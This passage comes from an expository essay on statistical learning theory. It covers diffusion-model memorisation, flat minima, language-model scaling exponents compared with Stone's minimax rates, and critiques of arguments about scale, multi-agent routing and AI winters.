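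Oko and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Yakovlev, and Ma and colleagues also analyse the best fit without proving that gradient descent reaches it. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proves a universal approximation theorem for in-context learning and does not analyse training. It constructs a single transformer that can predict any function in a class from examples in the prompt.

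### A perfect denoiser copies its training images

For diffusion models, reaching the best possible fit would actually be a disaster. If we place no limit on the network, the function that minimises the average denoising error on training images x₁, …, x_n is

best guess = w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − a·xᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

This is the kernel smoother from the discussion of attention, applied to whole training images. Each training image's weight is the probability that it is the source of the noisy image x. As the noise disappears, all the weight moves to one image, so the model generates only copies of its training images.

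In high dimension this happens long before the noise disappears. If two 64 by 64 colour images differ by 0.2 in every brightness value, the squared distance between them is about 490. When noise is added to one of them with a = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the correct image typically gets around 10^190 times the weight of the other. The perfect denoiser can therefore identify the training image with near certainty, even though a person would see a very noisy picture.

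Oko and colleagues avoid copying by limiting the number of nonzero weights, so the network is too small to store the training sample. They also stop removing noise slightly early. Real networks have no such carefully chosen limit, and with no restriction on the network, the model that minimizes the training loss would exactly reproduce the training sample. Yet diffusion models trained on large data sets mostly produce new images.

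### Two networks trained on different faces

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) tested how much a diffusion model depends on its training sample. They divided photographs of faces, reduced to 80 by 80 greyscale pixels, into sets with no images in common. They trained one network on each of two sets, then generated images with both networks from the same starting noise.

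With ten faces per set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000 faces per set, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not match any face in either set, so they had learned almost the same distribution from different data.

An image of this size has 6,400 dimensions, so Stone's theorems give no useful guarantee for 100,000 examples. The experiment nevertheless shows that the error due to the choice of sample was small. The total error could still have been large, because two networks of the same design can share a bias. In the extreme case, a model that always generated the same face, whatever its training data, would pass the agreement test perfectly.

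Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore also examined which representations the networks tend to learn. They found that the trained denoisers represent an image by oscillating patterns that follow its contours, keeping the strong patterns and suppressing the weak ones. On artificial images for which patterns of this kind are known to be optimal, the networks removed noise almost as well as possible. On other artificial images, which lie on a low-dimensional surface, the networks used the same patterns even though better ones exist, and so fell short of the optimum.

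### Why training stops short of copying

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, attribute the absence of copying to timing. They found that the model begins to generate good new images after a training time that does not depend on n, the number of training images, and begins to copy only later, after a time roughly proportional to n. With ten times as many images, copying therefore starts about ten times later, which leaves a much longer period in which to stop training. They observed this in networks trained on faces and derived it for a simpler network in which training adjusts only the last layer.

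This resembles Hongkang Yang's earlier result that training can pass close to the true distribution before converging to the training sample. In both cases, removing all the optimisation error would make the model worse.

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, give a different explanation, based on the network's design. A convolutional network predicts each pixel from a limited neighbourhood and applies the same rule at every position. It cannot compute the perfect denoiser, which requires comparing the whole noisy image with whole training images. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser possible under these two restrictions. It compares small patches, so it generates a mosaic of patches from different training images. A thousand training images and a mosaic of 16 patches would allow up to 1,000^16, or 10^48, combinations, though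 most would not fit together.

Their formula contains no trained weights, yet it predicted the images that small trained convolutional networks produced from given noise, with a typical squared correlation of about 0.9 or more. It was less accurate for networks with attention layers, which can combine distant parts of an image. At least in the small convolutional networks, the built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most prevents the network from copying training images and reduces the effective dimension of the problem from that of an image to that of a patch.

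The two explanations are compatible. A restricted design rules out some ways of copying the training data, and limited training time makes the remaining ones unlikely. Neither proves that the resulting distribution is the true one.

### Flat minima and the curse

A popular explanation of why gradient descent generalises is that it settles in flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. Large steps favour such minima. Near a minimum with curvature λ in some direction, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step. With η = 0.1, for example, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature is above 20. Minima whose curvature is at most 2/η in every direction are called stable.

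In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025; not the Liang who studied GANs) asked how much stability guarantees for regression with one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball. The gap between training error and test error tends to zero for all stable minima as the number of examples, n, grows. But the worst-case gap shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving it takes about 45 times as many examples in ten dimensions and about 10^15 times as many in a hundred.

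The problem arises near the edge of the ball. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a boundary and outputs zero on the other. If the boundary cuts off only a thin cap at the edge, the unit is active for very few examples, so it hardly affects the curvature of the average loss, even if its weights are huge. In ten dimensions, a boundary 90% of the way from the centre to the edge reduces the unit's contribution to the relevant measure by a factor of about 10^12. A high-dimensional ball also has room for exponentially many separate caps, and most of its volume is near the edge. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 19% of the volume in two dimensions and 65% in ten. A network can therefore use separate units to fit the noise in small groups of examples and still be at a flat minimum. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

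Gradient descent did find such minima in the experiments. The true function was linear, about the easiest target possible, with noise of standard deviation 1. With five input dimensions and between 32 and 512 examples, the squared error fell only as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many examples. In ten dimensions, with 512 examples and a large step size, the units were active on at most about 10% of the data, and the squared error was 1.1, close to the noise variance.

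Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, prevented this. The error in five dimensions then fell faster than n^(−0.5), and the error in the ten-dimensional experiment was only 0.055. This is consistent with theory, since the gap for networks with small weights shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension. Weight decay is a standard part of training large models, so the result is a reason for caution about one explanation of their success, but it doesn't imply that they will fail. Small weights help only if a network with small weights can represent the target, which is the strict condition in Barron's theorem.

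The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a ball. Photographs are not distributed this way, and Liang and colleagues point out that for other distributions the effect of flatness depends on the shape of the data. They leave deeper networks and other training algorithms to future work. Still, the result shows that flat minima are not enough in general to escape the curse of dimensionality.

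### A training method with a guarantee

It is possible to design a training method whose result one can prove to be good. Kratsios, Cheng and Roy (2025), in *Beyond Universal Approximation Theorems*, do this for continuous functions on a cube, using noisy examples at random positions. Their method has four steps:

1. Average the y-values of neighbouring examples to remove most of the noise.
2. Group inputs that have similar y-values and are close together, and train an attention layer to map each input to a representative of its group.
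3. Pass the representatives through random layers that make them easy to tell apart.
4. Fit the last layer by linear regression.

With enough examples, the trained network is, with high probability, close to the true function everywhere on the cube, not just on average. This goes beyond the classical universal approximation theorems.

But the first step, which is essentially the local average from Stone's proof, does the statistical estimation, and the network then stores the result. For general functions, the method needs about ε^(−d) trainable parameters to reach an error of ε. This is optimal up to logarithmic factors but still exponential in the dimension. Kratsios and colleagues obtain much smaller parameter counts when they adapt a trained network to a related task, provided that the target has many regions with similar values. They also looked for this property in standard image data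 sets.

Nobody trains large models this way, and Kratsios and colleagues do not propose it as a general replacement for current methods. They leave open whether stochastic gradient descent can achieve comparable guarantees.

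## What measured scaling curves imply about the difficulty of real data

Researchers can measure how fast gradient descent learns from real text or photographs, although no theorem gives the rate. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and record each model's loss on new data. The resulting scaling curves, most of them for language models, allow a rough comparison with Stone's rate.

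### A floor and two power laws

A common formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on n tokens is

L(N, n) = E + A/N^a + B/n^b

E is a floor that neither more parameters nor more data can lower. The second term comes from the model's limited size and is roughly approximation error, while the third comes from the limited amount of data and is roughly estimation error. Both include some optimisation error. The data exponent b is the number to compare with Stone's rate.

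Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted this formula to 240 training runs from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. With the loss in nats per token, they found approximately

L(N, n) = 1.82 + 478/N^0.347 + 2,144/n^0.367

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the three terms are 1.82, 0.08 and 0.07. Ten times as much data would reduce the last term to 0.03, but the total loss would fall only from 1.97 to 1.93. Fitting a power law with no floor to these two totals would give an exponent of about 0.01 instead of 0.367.

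Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can more than halve a fitted exponent. For six models from the Pythia series, omitting the floor changed the parameter exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the fit's squared error almost ten times as large.

### Data exponents since 2020

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports a data exponent of 0.095 from a fit with no floor. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports 0.28 from a fit with a floor, and the 2026 refit of the same runs gives 0.37. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, most of the exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6.

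They also trained new, small models on educational web pages. The average data exponent was 0.51 for two-layer transformers that read 100 tokens at a time. With a different way of scaling the weights and learning rates, and only 50 tokens at a time, it was 0.41 for two layers and 0.36 for four. The fitted exponents also depend on the range of data included, so the second decimal place means little.

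### Hundreds of times the worst-case exponent

The excess loss of a language model is a KL divergence, and the optimal worst-case KL divergence for densities of smoothness p falls like n^(−2p/(2p+d)). For p = 2 and the 3,072 dimensions of a 32 by 32 colour image, the exponent is 0.0013. The two-layer transformers receive 100 tokens, each represented by at least 64 numbers, so their input has at least 6,400 coordinates. With the same smoothness, 6,400 dimensions would give an exponent of 0.0006. The measured exponents are hundreds of times larger.

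We can also calculate d/p from b. If b = 2p/(2p + d), then d/p = 2/b − 2. The table gives this ratio for several fits, along with the factor by which the data must grow to halve the part of the loss that depends on data.

| Fit | Data exponent b | Factor in n to halve this part | Implied d/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 0.095 | 1,500 | 19 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 12 | 5.1 |
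| Barkeshli and colleagues, refit of the same runs | 0.37 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers | 0.51 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, four layers | 0.36 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Worst case for p = 2, d = 3,072 | 0.0013 | 10^231 | 1,536 |

An exponent of 0.28 corresponds to a d/p of about 5. By this measure, text is about as hard to learn as the worst density of smoothness 2 in ten dimensions, or of smoothness 1 in five dimensions.

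For text, a worst case can be defined without smoothness by assuming that the next-token probabilities after each context are unrelated to those after any other. Learning them would take more than 10^47 tokens of data for contexts of just nine tokens. In the refitted formula, the data term falls from about 1.1 nats per token at a billion tokens of data to 0.08 at a trillion, so the models learned a great deal from a tiny fraction of the data that the worst case requires.

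### Why the implied ratio is only suggestive

Converting a scaling curve to a value of d/p assumes a smooth density, which text does not have, so the value does not measure any property of the text. Even for images, the conversion gives only the ratio of d to p, both of which are unknown. The rate for KL divergence also assumes that the density stays between two positive constants, but in most contexts nearly all tokens have probabilities close to zero.

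Another problem is that a curve depends on the model and training method as well as the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by repeatedly moving from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour in a random network of 8,192 points and about 50,000 links. This is a Markov chain with a finite table of probabilities, so simply counting transitions gives an excess loss that falls like 1/n. The transformers' data exponent averaged only 0.75, rather than 1. Putting 0.75 into the formula gives d/p = 0.7, but the correct ratio is 0. The shortfall must come from the transformers, their training or the limited range of n.

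The exponent is also a coarse measure of difficulty. The same researchers trained two-layer transformers on artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities taken from real web pages. The data exponent averaged 0.55 for this text, 0.47 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, 0.46 for text from a two-layer transformer, and 0.41 for real text. Each average has a spread of 0.05 to 0.09 between model sizes. Real text is far more complicated than the artificial text, yet their exponents differ by only 0.14, so much of the difference in difficulty must lie in the constants.

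Imperfect training usually makes data look harder to learn than they are, since a better method could learn faster from the same sample. The fitted floor, E, can make them look easier. Suppose part of the excess loss falls at the worst-case rate of n^(−0.0013). Going from a billion tokens to a trillion would reduce that part by less than 1%, so it would look constant on a scaling curve, and the fit would include nearly all of it in E. The floor may therefore contain patterns that are nearly impossible to learn, as well as the true entropy of text. We can conclude from scaling curves that the part of the loss that fell was far easier to remove than the worst case, but not how much learnable structure remains in the floor.

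### Exponents from the dimension of the data

One family of theories derives the exponent from the intrinsic dimension m of the data. Its main sources are *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2024). Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter explains the idea in terms of the distance between examples. For squared error, the argument runs as follows:

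1. If n examples cover an m-dimensional surface, neighbouring examples are about n^(−1/m) apart.
2. A method that copies the value of the nearest example makes an error proportional to this distance, so its squared error falls like n^(−2/m).
3. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. If it interpolates well between neighbouring examples, its error is proportional to the square of the distance, and its squared error falls like n^(−4/m).

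These are the rates for exact observations, n^(−2p/m), with p = 1 and p = 2. A network may learn faster when the target has helpful structure, so the theory predicts an exponent of at least 4/m. This prediction applies when the model is large enough and the data are the bottleneck. If the model is small and the data are plentiful, the gap between its loss and the loss it would reach with unlimited data falls like 1/n, because only the random variation of the sample remains.

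The researchers tested the theory by measuring the exponent and the dimension separately. In many of the experiments, a student network learned to imitate a random teacher network, which let them choose the dimension m. According to the Alignment Newsletter, most exponents were close to 4/m. For GPT-style language models, however, the exponent was well above 4/m. This is consistent with the theory, which gives only a lower limit on the exponent, but the dimension did not predict the exponent for language. Havrilla and Liao (2024) later extended this approach to transformers, again with an exponent that depends on the intrinsic dimension.

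In *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026) interpret network layers as solutions of a differential equation and reach a weaker lower limit of 2/m for the parameter exponent a. They tested their theory on artificial targets in one, two and four dimensions, where the error of trained networks fell at roughly the predicted rate. They then estimated the dimension of real data as 2/a, using published exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues, and a 2020 study of other kinds of data by Henighan and colleagues. The last column of the table shows the dimensions that the 4/m rule would give.

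| Data | Parameter exponent a | Dimension 2/a | Dimension 4/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.076 | 26 | 53 |
| Language (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.35 | 5.7 | 11 |
| Short, low-resolution video | 0.24 | 8.3 | 17 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.38 | 5.3 | 11 |

The two language rows should agree if the exponent depends on the data alone, but they differ by a factor of more than four. Miñoza and colleagues attribute this to Kaplan and colleagues training their large models on too little data. The missing floor is another likely cause. Either way, the estimate depends heavily on how people trained the models and fitted the curves. Miñoza and colleagues call the figures order-of-magnitude estimates.

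The figures are also lower limits, because structure other than low dimension can raise the exponent. The estimate for video is well below the 26 to 43 dimensions that nearest-neighbour distances give for ImageNet photographs. A true dimension of 40 would fit both results, so their agreement is a weak test of the theory.

The theory faces a more basic difficulty with text because, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold. Their random walks have no obvious manifold either, but models trained on them still showed power laws.

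### Exponents from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of a text collection. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance t between them. The other is how much a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token. They assume that both follow power laws:

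1. The strongest correlation between tokens t places apart is proportional to t^(−β).
2. A sample of n tokens measures such correlations with a random error of about n^(−1/2). A correlation is therefore detectable only up to a distance of about n^(1/(2β)), the model's prediction horizon.
3. A perfect predictor that sees only the last t tokens has an excess loss, compared with one that sees the whole past, proportional to t^(−γ).
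4. If the model makes nearly full use of the tokens within its horizon, its excess loss is proportional to the horizon raised to the power −γ, which is n^(−γ/(2β)).

The second step resembles Stone's argument about an undetectable bump, since both compare a weak signal with the noise in a sample. But Stone considers any bump that smoothness allows, while Cagnetta and colleagues measure the strength of the signals in real text.

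Tests of the theory used TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. Doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times as much data and reduces the excess loss by 20%. For WikiText, β is 0.94 and γ is 0.265, so the predicted exponent is 0.141.

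Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within their margins of error, over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts how the loss depends on context length, and checking this is a more demanding test than matching a single slope. When they rescaled the learning curves for different context lengths by the measured values of β and γ, the curves fell on nearly the same line.

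The curse of dimensionality could enter at the fourth step. If text has an entropy of 3 bits per token, ten times as much data lengthens the contexts that a lookup table can cover by only about one token. In the theory, ten times as much TinyStories data makes the horizon 3.7 times as long. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods, shallow networks and models that count token strings to fail at this step. They checked the assumption for their transformers by measuring the loss with contexts of up to 12 tokens. Once there was enough data to detect the relevant correlations, this loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell. The transformers must therefore have been sharing evidence between contexts, which a lookup table cannot do.

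The evidence has several limitations:

- **Source of γ.** Nobody can count enough long contexts to measure γ directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. The prediction is therefore not independent of neural networks, though several kinds of model gave similar values.
- **Short horizons.** The largest data sets gave horizons of a few tens of tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can read 100,000 or more at a time. On WikiText, the correlations already follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens.
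- **The floor.** The theory concerns the excess loss, but the rescaled curves show the total loss. This may be one reason why the exponents are lower than the 0.36 to 0.51 that Barkeshli and colleagues found with a fitted floor.

Unlike Stone's exponent, the predicted exponent is also not a limit on all estimators. Convolutional networks can learn artificial text with a simple hierarchical structure faster than this theory predicts, because they apply the same rule at every position. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some undiscovered architecture might also learn natural language faster than predicted.

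### Do small exponents amount to a wall?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, take 0.1 as a generous estimate of the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found. At that rate, making the error ten times smaller takes 10^10 times the resources. Monte Carlo simulation, which averages random samples, needs only 100 times as many. For computing power alone, they use an exponent of 0.05, which raises the factor to 10^20. They conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

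The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the whole loss as error. In the refitted formula, most of the loss is irreducible, so no amount of data could reduce the total tenfold. Reducing the data term tenfold takes about 530 times as much data. When data and parameters increase in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls as a power law in computing power, with an exponent of 0.16 to 0.18 depending on the fitting method. A tenfold reduction then takes between 400,000 and 2 million times as much computing power. Returns do diminish steeply, but the required increase in computing power is at least 10^13 times smaller than Coveney and Succi's figure.

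"Wall" is also a strong word for this. Coveney and Succi formally define a wall as a change in the sign of the exponent, after which more resources make the results worse, and they acknowledge that this has not happened. Even the smallest published exponents are much larger than the worst case. Coveney and Succi note that an exponent of 0.1 is far better than a grid method could achieve in high dimension. To match it for a text of 1,000 letters, treated as a point in 1,000 dimensions, a grid method would need 100th-order accuracy.

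They attribute the small exponents to networks turning normally distributed inputs into outputs with frequent extreme values, which are hard to learn accurately. They add that large data sets contain many accidental correlations. The first mechanism is a property of the network, so it should slow learning on any data. But small transformers reached an exponent of 0.75 on random walks, which is hard to reconcile with that expectation.

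The inference from loss to usefulness is even weaker. Coveney and Succi concede that loss is not an approximation error and that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm. A large change in knowledge can also change average loss only slightly, as in the earlier example of birthdays.

Coveney and Succi cited GPT-4.5 as a much larger model that brought no substantial gains in mathematics or science, and thought it highly unlikely that agents built from language models would scale sustainably. Later models did make such gains. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the evaluator METR (2025) measured the length of tasks by how long they take skilled humans. The length that the best models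 could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about an hour by March 2025.

These achievements show that small exponents are a poor guide to what models can do. The loss may still fall just as slowly with data as before, and the models still make mistakes. Coveney and Succi themselves suggested a more productive approach, in which a language model proposes ideas and other parts of the system test them. In mathematics, where a checker can reject a faulty proof, a model can be useful even if many of its attempts are wrong.

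## How the two results are used in arguments about large models

### From expressive power to success

Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google and later chief scientist of OpenAI, gave an unusually explicit version of the optimistic argument in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. Sutskever said the main question in machine learning was whether some setting of a model's parameters solves the problem. If so, the rest is "only a matter of getting the data and training it". Lecture slides from the University of Toronto summarize the conclusion as "Success is guaranteed".

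Sutskever's argument that good parameters exist rests on the speed of human object recognition, not on a universal approximation theorem. People recognise objects in a fraction of a second, even though a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second. A tenth of a second leaves time for about ten steps in sequence, so Sutskever concluded that a network of 10 or 15 layers should be able to do the same. This is more useful than universal approximation, which puts no limit on the network's size, because the brain is evidence that a network of feasible size can recognise objects.

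Fixing the network's size also makes it much safer to infer that it can learn a function from the fact that it can represent it. A network with W parameters of 16 bits each can be treated as a program of 16W bits, so the earlier bound for short programs applies. If some setting of the parameters labels every image correctly, and training finds a setting that fits the whole sample, about 1,100 examples per parameter are enough for an error of 1%, whatever the dimension. The network with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million parameters, so this guarantee would have required about 66 billion images, while they had 1.2 million.

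The network's success therefore went far beyond what the argument could justify. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* quotes Sutskever as saying there are "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" that training a neural network will succeed. According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, Sutskever and a fellow speaker also admitted that the excitement about deep learning rested on empirical evidence.

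Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the broader claim in a September 2024 essay that humanity had discovered "an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data", according to VentureBeat. If he meant that the algorithm could do this given unlimited data, so can a histogram, for every distribution with a density. But no algorithm can learn every distribution from a realistic amount of data.

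Altman added that the algorithm really learns the underlying rules that produce the data. However, data can follow a simple rule that is infeasible to learn from examples. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of AES, a standard encryption method. With a 128-bit key, two blocks of text and their encrypted versions almost certainly determine the key, so the data contain enough information to identify the rule. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to encrypt new blocks from such examples. Altman's next claim, that more data and computing power make models better at solving hard problems, is empirical and has much better support.

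### What Gato tested

The argument from scale often mentions no theorem. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) presented their statement about scaling data, computing power and parameters as a hypothesis, but Liao and colleagues left out the words "We hypothesize that" when they quoted it. Reed and colleagues also wrote that no agent can be expected to excel at every imaginable control task, especially far from its training data. They based their optimism on measured scaling laws and on the historical tendency of general methods to overtake specialised ones as computing power grows.

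Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, learned 604 tasks, including playing video games, controlling simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm, mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents. On a scale where a random player scores 0% and the specialist 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the tasks. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, but the specialists it imitated still did better. On the hardest level of BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows written instructions, Gato scored 75%, while two systems trained on that level alone scored 77% and 90%.

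These results show that one network of moderate size can learn hundreds of different tasks at once. They provide little evidence about tasks that no specialist can already do, since the simulated control data alone contained about 1.5 trillion tokens of demonstrations. More recent versions of the argument also appeal to experience. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the success of large pretrained models as a sign that scaling can lead to generalisation, and adds that progress also depends on how much a model extracts from its data.

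### Many agents against one model

Liao and colleagues reasonably assume that there are K tasks and that the inputs of each lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, which has D. In their system, a router classifies each input by task and sends it to an agent trained for that task. They conclude that the error of a single model falls like N^(−1/D) with N examples, while the error of the routed system falls like N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the hardest task. These are the rates for exact observations of a function with bounded slope.

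They take the single model's rate from Stone's lower bound, which they correctly state for any estimator. A router with a set of agents is also an estimator, so if we know only that the function has a bounded slope in D dimensions, the bound applies to the routed system too. If we also know that the inputs lie on low-dimensional surfaces, the bound with D no longer applies to either system, and Nakada and Imaizumi proved that single networks can adapt to the lower dimension d. The table shows the errors for a million examples with D = 100 and d = 5, ignoring constants.

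| What is true of the data | One network | Routed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded slope, inputs anywhere in 100 dimensions | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Bounded slope, inputs on surfaces of at most 5 dimensions | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Liao and colleagues compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. The exponential advantage comes entirely from letting the agents use structure that the single model is not allowed to use.

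They argue in an appendix that the effective dimension of the combined data grows with the number of tasks. But a finite union of surfaces has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member. Two curves on a sheet of paper, for example, are still one-dimensional when taken together. Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem covers such unions as long as the target function is smooth. If two surfaces cross and the tasks require different answers there, both a single network and a router have difficulty near the crossing.

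A second argument, the "Average Trap", is that training a single model on tasks with different best parameters forces a compromise, so it does worse on each task than a specialist. Suppose a model's output is always the value of its one parameter. If one task requires the output 0 and the other 10, the best compromise under squared loss is 5, which is wrong for both. But if the input reveals the task, a model with two parameters can get both right. The trap exists only when the model is too small to represent the combined function, and universal approximation theorems guarantee that a large enough network can represent it. Liao and colleagues themselves assume unlimited capacity when they derive their rates.

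Their argument is stronger when they point out that gradients from different tasks can conflict during training. *SEAgent* (2025) gives an example from agents that learn to use computer software by practising. Training one agent on several programs at once worked less well than training a specialist for each. The researchers then trained a single model on the specialists' successful runs and let it practise further on all the programs. This model did better than the specialists combined. The single model could therefore hold all the skills, and the difficulty was finding a good way to train it.

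Systems of agents may still be worth building. They can use tools, look things up and check one another's work, which a single pass through a network cannot do. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that current systems often fail, and blame poor design. Stone's theorem does not imply that agents have these advantages or that poor design causes the failures.

### A limit that holds in every decade

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, use both results to interpret the history of the AI winters, two periods in the mid-1970s and around 1990 when funding for AI and confidence in it fell. They argue that the leading methods of the time faced mathematical barriers, one of which was Stone's rate. At that rate, with 10,000 examples and smoothness p = 2, a worst-case error of 0.1 is possible in at most four dimensions, ignoring constants. They say that the barriers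 are compatible with the history but did not by themselves cause it.

Even this limited use of Stone's theorem has a problem, because the theorem applied equally in 1990 and 2020. Larger data sets alone cannot explain what changed. In a hundred dimensions with p = 2, a million times as much data reduces the worst-case error by only 23%. If high dimension held back the methods of 1990, later methods must have succeeded because the new networks could exploit structure in the targets. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar list learned representations and task structure among the remedies, but they also describe scaling laws as a way of navigating Stone's barrier, which they say still governs estimation at a point. The measured exponents are hundreds of times larger than the worst case allows for p = 2, which suggests that the barrier does not apply to the part of the loss that fell.

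In one argument, a method counts as structurally fragile if at least two of three conditions hold: it cannot represent some of the targets, finding good parameters is intractable in the worst case, and statistical guarantees require more data than anyone has. Today's large models seem to meet the last two. Training is still NP-hard in the worst case, and standard guarantees for networks of this size are still too weak to be useful. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish the methods that stalled from the ones that worked.

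Optimistic accounts count universal approximation among the breakthroughs that ended the AI winters. They rightly add that it concerns what a network can represent in principle, and they give depth a larger role. For example, a three-layer network of moderate size can compute a particular function of d inputs that a two-layer network can approximate only if its size grows exponentially with d.

### Does expressive power make learning harder?

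Zhao draws nearly the opposite conclusion from universality. The more functions a class contains, the more data a learner needs to choose among them, so expressive power can hurt learning. For example, the class of all computable yes-or-no functions has infinite VC dimension.

This is correct, but it rules out only a uniform guarantee. The earlier bound for short programs implies that, even with a large class, a learner with unlimited computing time can learn simple functions from few examples if it favors them by picking the shortest program consistent with its sample.

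Zhao also explains why worst-case results often don't predict what happens in practice. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but the programs people write mostly have conventional loops and predictable recursion. Zhao reports that automated tools decided whether each of the 2,057 programs in a 2025 benchmark stops, and that language models reached comparable accuracy. Stone's theorems give no reason why text and photographs should differ from programs in this respect, as the pessimistic argument requires.

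### Valid sentences without the whole language

Even if the pessimistic conclusion is right and no model has learned the distribution of text, a model could still be useful, because producing good text may be easier than learning how probable every text is.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved a theorem of this kind in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They define a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all valid Python programs. The learner has a finite or infinite list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and reveals its strings one at a time in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string, the learner must produce a string it has not seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one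 algorithm succeeds for every such list, every K and every order. The theorem involves no probabilities or smoothness assumptions.

By contrast, Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980 showed that identifying K is usually impossible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with arithmetic progressions, sets of evenly spaced whole numbers that continue forever upwards or in both directions. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner ever stops making these guesses, the adversary keeps going upwards, and the learner never identifies the correct progression. If the learner keeps making them, the adversary ends up listing all whole numbers, and the learner never settles on a guess.

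Two examples from the progression are enough to generate new members, even though no number of examples can determine which progression it is. If 3 and 11 belong to the progression, its spacing must divide 8, so 19, 27 and 35 also belong.

For a general list, an obvious strategy is to generate from the first candidate that contains all the examples so far. As Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, explain, this can get stuck. If the first candidate contains all strings and K contains only those of even length, no example ever rules out the first candidate, and the learner may produce odd-length strings forever. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the algorithm that avoids this problem:

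1. After n examples, remove every candidate that lacks one of them.
2. Go through the remaining candidates in order and keep only those that lie inside every remaining candidate before them. This leaves a chain in which each language is contained in the previous one.
3. Among the first n candidates on the original list, take the last one that is in the chain, and produce an unseen string from it.

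Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list. Each one that does not contain all of K lacks some string of K and drops out when that string appears. Once all of these have dropped out, every remaining candidate before K contains K, so K is in the chain. Every later language in the chain is a subset of K, so its strings are valid.

The theorem gives no general limit on how many examples this takes. When the list of candidates is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a limit that depends only on the list. For the two languages in the example above, generation needs no examples, because even-length strings are valid in both. However, Zhao notes that even some simple classes of languages pose computational obstacles to generation.

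Valid text also need not be true. The theorem assumes that every example belongs to K, so it applies to generating true statements only if the training text contains no falsehoods. Still, the theorem undermines the argument that a model cannot produce good new text because it has not learned the distribution. As Zhao puts it, a model that writes code does not have to recover the complete grammar of Python.

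### The price in breadth

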